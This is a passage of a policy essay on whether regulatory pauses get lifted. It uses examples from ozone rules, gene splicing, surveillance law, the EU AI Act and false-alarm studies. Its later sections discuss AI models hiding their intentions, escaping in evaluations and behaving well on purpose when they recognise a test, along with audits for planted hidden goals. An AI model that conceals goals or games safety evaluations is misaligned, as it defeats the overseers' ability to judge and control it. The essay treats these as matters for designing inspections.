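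New evidence arrived within months of the Montreal Protocol's signing in September 1987. In March 1988, a panel of more than 100 scientists reported that ozone had also thinned over the northern hemisphere, and that chlorine from man-made chemicals was mainly responsible for the hole over Antarctica. The treaty's own panels reported in 1989, and in June 1990 the members agreed to phase out CFCs completely. That adjustment took effect about eight months later, in March 1991. An amendment from the same meeting, which added other chemicals, needed 20 ratifications and did not take effect until August 1992.

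Members have used this power almost entirely to tighten the rules. Where a ban went too far, they granted exemptions, such as one for the CFCs in asthma inhalers. So the treaty shows that governments can speed up a restriction, but gives little evidence of whether they would lift one. A country that expects to be outvoted may also refuse to join an AI treaty with such a clause.

### Relaxing the rules on gene splicing

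The rules on recombinant DNA, made by joining genes from different organisms, moved in the other direction. In July 1974, a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues to stop certain experiments because nobody knew whether the altered bacteria could spread disease. Scientists met at Asilomar in California the following February and agreed to resume most of the work under safety precautions. In June 1976, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines that bound the researchers it funded. The guidelines prohibited six types of experiment and assigned the rest to four levels of laboratory containment.

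The evidence that followed was mostly reassuring. At a meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977, infectious disease specialists concluded that researchers were very unlikely to turn the weakened strain of *E. coli* used in most experiments into an epidemic germ. Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of the NIH tested a bad case by putting the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria, and found that this made the virus far less infectious than its natural form. A man who lived near the laboratory had sued to stop the experiment, but a judge let it go ahead in 1978.

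The NIH relaxed the guidelines that December, two and a half years after issuing them, and went further in January 1980. It could do this by consulting its advisers and the public and then publishing a new version. Congress had considered several bills on the research in 1977 but passed none. If it had written the containment levels into law, lowering them would have required another act of Congress.

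The agency that relaxed the rules also paid for the research, which gave it a reason to want them relaxed. The guidelines also let most experiments continue, and scientists learned from those experiments, which is another advantage that a pause on AI might lack. If the lawsuit had succeeded, it would have kept scientists from gathering some of the evidence that the caution was excessive.

### Nine renewals

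Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and set 16 of its surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005. In March 2006, Congress made 14 of them permanent. It kept renewing the other two, one of which, section 215, let the FBI demand business records. Congress had renewed section 215 nine times by the end of 2019, counting short extensions.

From 2006, the National Security Agency used section 215 to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk, with the approval of a secret court. Congress renewed the section several times between 2009 and 2011 without openly debating this programme. The public learned of the programme in June 2013, after Edward Snowden, a contractor for the agency, revealed it to journalists. In January 2014, an independent federal board reported that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States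 in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a terrorism investigation.

Congress ended the bulk collection in June 2015, two years after the leak and nine years after the programme began under section 215. The expiry date helped then, because the powers had just lapsed and their supporters needed a deal to restore them. Section 215 lapsed again in March 2020, when the House, the Senate and the president could not agree on terms, and Congress did not renew it. Congress had first granted the power for about four years, but it lasted more than 18. Investigators could still use it in cases that began before it lapsed.

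A sunset clause on an AI pause would force similar votes. If the decisive evidence were a company's confidential test results, most legislators would again vote without having seen it.

### A delay before the rules began

The European Union corrected part of its AI Act before that part applied. Most of the duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or controls a medical device, were due to begin on 2 August 2026. On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed a delay, which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The change took 250 days and came six days before the deadline. The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

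In the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), legislators give two main reasons. Technical standards for how companies should comply were late, and so were the national authorities that would enforce the rules. Both delays are evidence about readiness, but they don't show whether the duties would protect anyone, since no company had yet had to follow them.

FoxxeLabs' *EU AI Act Implementation Faces Further Delays as August 2026 Deadline Approaches* (2026) reports that the Commission first proposed to make the start depend on when standards and other support became available, with final dates in case they never did. Legislators chose fixed dates instead, and Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to count on another extension. Fixed dates are easier to plan around, but early progress can't bring them forward. Arthur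 Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reports that by December 2026 the Commission had recognised the first official standard under the Act, on quality management. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) reports that Germany had also named the authorities that will enforce the law.

The delay will have some permanent effects. A company that sells a system before the new date can keep selling the same model without meeting the new duties, as long as it does not significantly change the design. Each extra month of delay therefore exempts more products. The exemption is narrower for systems intended for public authorities.

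The same regulation also tightened the Act. It banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material and, in response to the spread of "nudification" apps, systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. The European Union can evidently amend a major law in about eight months when a deadline is close and many governments want the change. It is harder to say whether evidence or lobbying did more to cause the delay, because the missing standards were a reason for it, but American pressure and complaints from companies also favored it.

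### Counting false alarms

These four cases can't show how often governments restrict something harmless. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) tried to find out in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. They searched for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares", interviewed experts in universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks, and collected 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm, most of them from a few books.

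A case counted as a real false alarm only if regulators had acted on the suspected risk and later science gave at least "high confidence", meaning 67% or more, that the risk did not exist. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, list all 88 with their verdicts:

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The science is unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
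| Regulators never acted | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only some of the harms | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between", but their method can't establish that. They started from published complaints rather than a sample of precautionary rules, so they can't say what share of such rules were mistakes, and they would have missed any needless rule that nobody wrote about. The result also depends on how the unsettled cases turn out. If half of them proved harmless, and regulators had acted in each of those, there would be 20 false alarms and 44 real risks.

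In *Regulatory False Positives*, the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox (2007) argues that the verdicts are too generous to regulators because the criteria can label a risk as real when nobody has demonstrated any harm. For example, they treat deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values, and uncertain statistical links as known causes. The list gives him some support, since it counts the flavouring monosodium glutamate as a real risk although the US Food and Drug Administration considers it generally safe. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might classify some cases differently, but are confident that the number of false alarms would stay small.

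The four confirmed errors are more useful than the total for understanding correction. In March 1976, President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country against a swine flu that had infected soldiers at a New Jersey base. The epidemic never came, and officials suspended the programme that December after about 40 million people had been vaccinated and there were reports of a rare nerve disease among them. In 1971, the Agriculture Department had farmers plant extra maize because it expected a blight to destroy much of the crop, but the harvest showed that it had overestimated the danger.

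The other two errors took much longer to correct. Congress required a cancer warning on saccharin, an artificial sweetener, in 1977, after it caused bladder tumours in rats. Congress dropped the warning in 2000, once most scientists agreed that the mechanism behind the rat tumours did not apply to people. American regulators withdrew permission for irradiated bacon in 1968 and approved no new uses of food irradiation until the 1980s, though the World Health Organization and others had come to consider irradiated food safe.

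Hansen and Tickner suggest that regulators can catch over-regulation quickly. Regulators did so when a flu season or a harvest tested the prediction. With saccharin, scientists had to show that it would not cause harm, and the correction took 23 years. A mistaken AI pause would be more like the saccharin case than the swine flu case, because there would be no date by which the feared disaster had clearly failed to happen.

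### Why a temporary pause might never end

For a related reason, some opponents of a pause expect it to last indefinitely. Many people who fear advanced AI worry that a model could hide its intentions even under close examination. If the law required developers to prove that a model had no hidden intentions, they might fail for decades, even if the model was safe. After a six-month pause, nothing would have been proved, and legislators would extend it.

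Other pressures would also prolong a pause. Critics expect a jump in capability when a pause ends, and that jump would look more frightening with each year of delay. People who wanted to protect their jobs would have a reason to keep the pause, whatever they thought of the original danger. Regulators could also end the pause officially but keep it in effect by setting conditions that no company could meet. In 2023, one opponent estimated a 10% to 50% chance of open-ended legal restrictions that would delay advanced AI by more than ten years.

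Some temporary pauses have become permanent, while others have been lifted. Germany ordered its seven oldest nuclear reactors to shut for three months after the Fukushima accident in March 2011. None restarted, and that summer parliament voted to close the rest by 2022. But the 1974 pause on recombinant DNA lasted only about seven months, and in 2017 the US government lifted a 2014 pause on funding certain experiments that could make viruses more dangerous. Opponents also cite the 1958 halt to nuclear tests, which led to a lasting treaty in 1963. But the Soviet Union had resumed testing in 1961, so that halt is a better example of a pause that collapsed.

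An AI pause might collapse too. The price of computing has tended to halve every two to three years. If a ban made chips ten times as expensive, falling prices would cancel the effect in about seven to ten years, and governments would have to police ever smaller computers. Opponents fear that this would end in worldwide surveillance. Defenders reply that countries would almost certainly abandon a pause before accepting such surveillance. If they are right, a pause would be less of a threat to liberty, though it would also help less with a danger that takes decades to solve.

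Another reply is that a pause can be lifted in stages. Governments could keep strict rules on dangerous systems indefinitely while approving particular kinds as evidence of their safety accumulated, much as the NIH did with experiments. This answers the worry about a total ban, but for a company whose model never qualified, the rules would be little different from a ban.

### Exit tests that do not require proof

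The strongest answer is to let a restriction end without proof that the model is safe. In the hypothetical trigger described earlier, the restriction ended if a model escaped in no more than 1 of 300 attempts. A model that passed could still be dangerous, but one with a true escape rate above about 1.6% would have less than a 5% chance of passing. Legislators would have to decide whether that chance was low enough, as they already do for medicines and aircraft.

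This test fails if the model recognises it and behaves well on purpose. An exit test could therefore also include a blind test of the inspectors, like the one Anthropic gave four auditing teams. If the inspectors found 59 out of 59 planted goals, that would be evidence, at the 95% confidence level, that they catch at least 95% of goals of that kind.

Suppose people thought there was a 10% chance that a new model had a hidden goal. If inspectors who catch 95% of such goals found nothing, the chance would fall to about 0.6%. Someone who feared extinction might still refuse to lift the measure, and could point out that a goal that arises by accident in a stronger model may be harder to find than a planted one. If inspectors caught accidental goals half as often, the chance would fall only to about 5.5%.

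The law also has to specify what happens when the results are unclear. If the pause continues by default, the opponents' prediction may come true, and if it ends by default, companies benefit from unclear tests. A middle course would be to allow one limited step, such as training a model with twice as much computing power, and then repeat the inspection. Going from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations takes a little over three doublings, or about 20 months at six months each. Inspectors would have stronger models to practise on than under a complete stop, but each step would carry some of the risk that the pause was meant to avoid.

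### What would settle it

Historians could make a better list of moratoriums than either side has used. They would include every temporary halt to a technology that a national government has announced since 1945, even forgotten ones, and record whether it ended on time, became a ban or collapsed. They would also record whether the government stated an exit condition at the start and whether officials could lift the halt without a vote. If halts with a stated exit condition mostly ended when it was met, the fear of an indefinite pause would be a reason to draft the exit condition carefully. If governments usually changed the condition instead, that would be a good reason not to start a pause.

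To count false alarms properly, researchers could draw 200 health and safety rules at random from official records of the 1970s and 1980s. Two panels, one chosen by critics of precaution and one by its defenders, could judge each suspected risk by today's evidence. Disagreements between the panels would show how much the answer depends on who is judging. For each rule that both panels called a mistake, the researchers could measure how many years passed between the first good evidence of the mistake and its correction.

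Supporters and opponents of an AI pause could test each other's sincerity without a pause. Each side would write down which inspection results would persuade it to let a stronger model go ahead, and an independent group would run those inspections on existing models. If supporters could not name any result that would satisfy them, or opponents objected to every test that a model might fail, that would suggest insincerity well before Congress voted. Europe will provide another test. If the standards are ready by the end of 2027 and legislators postpone the high-risk duties again, missing standards will no longer explain the delay.
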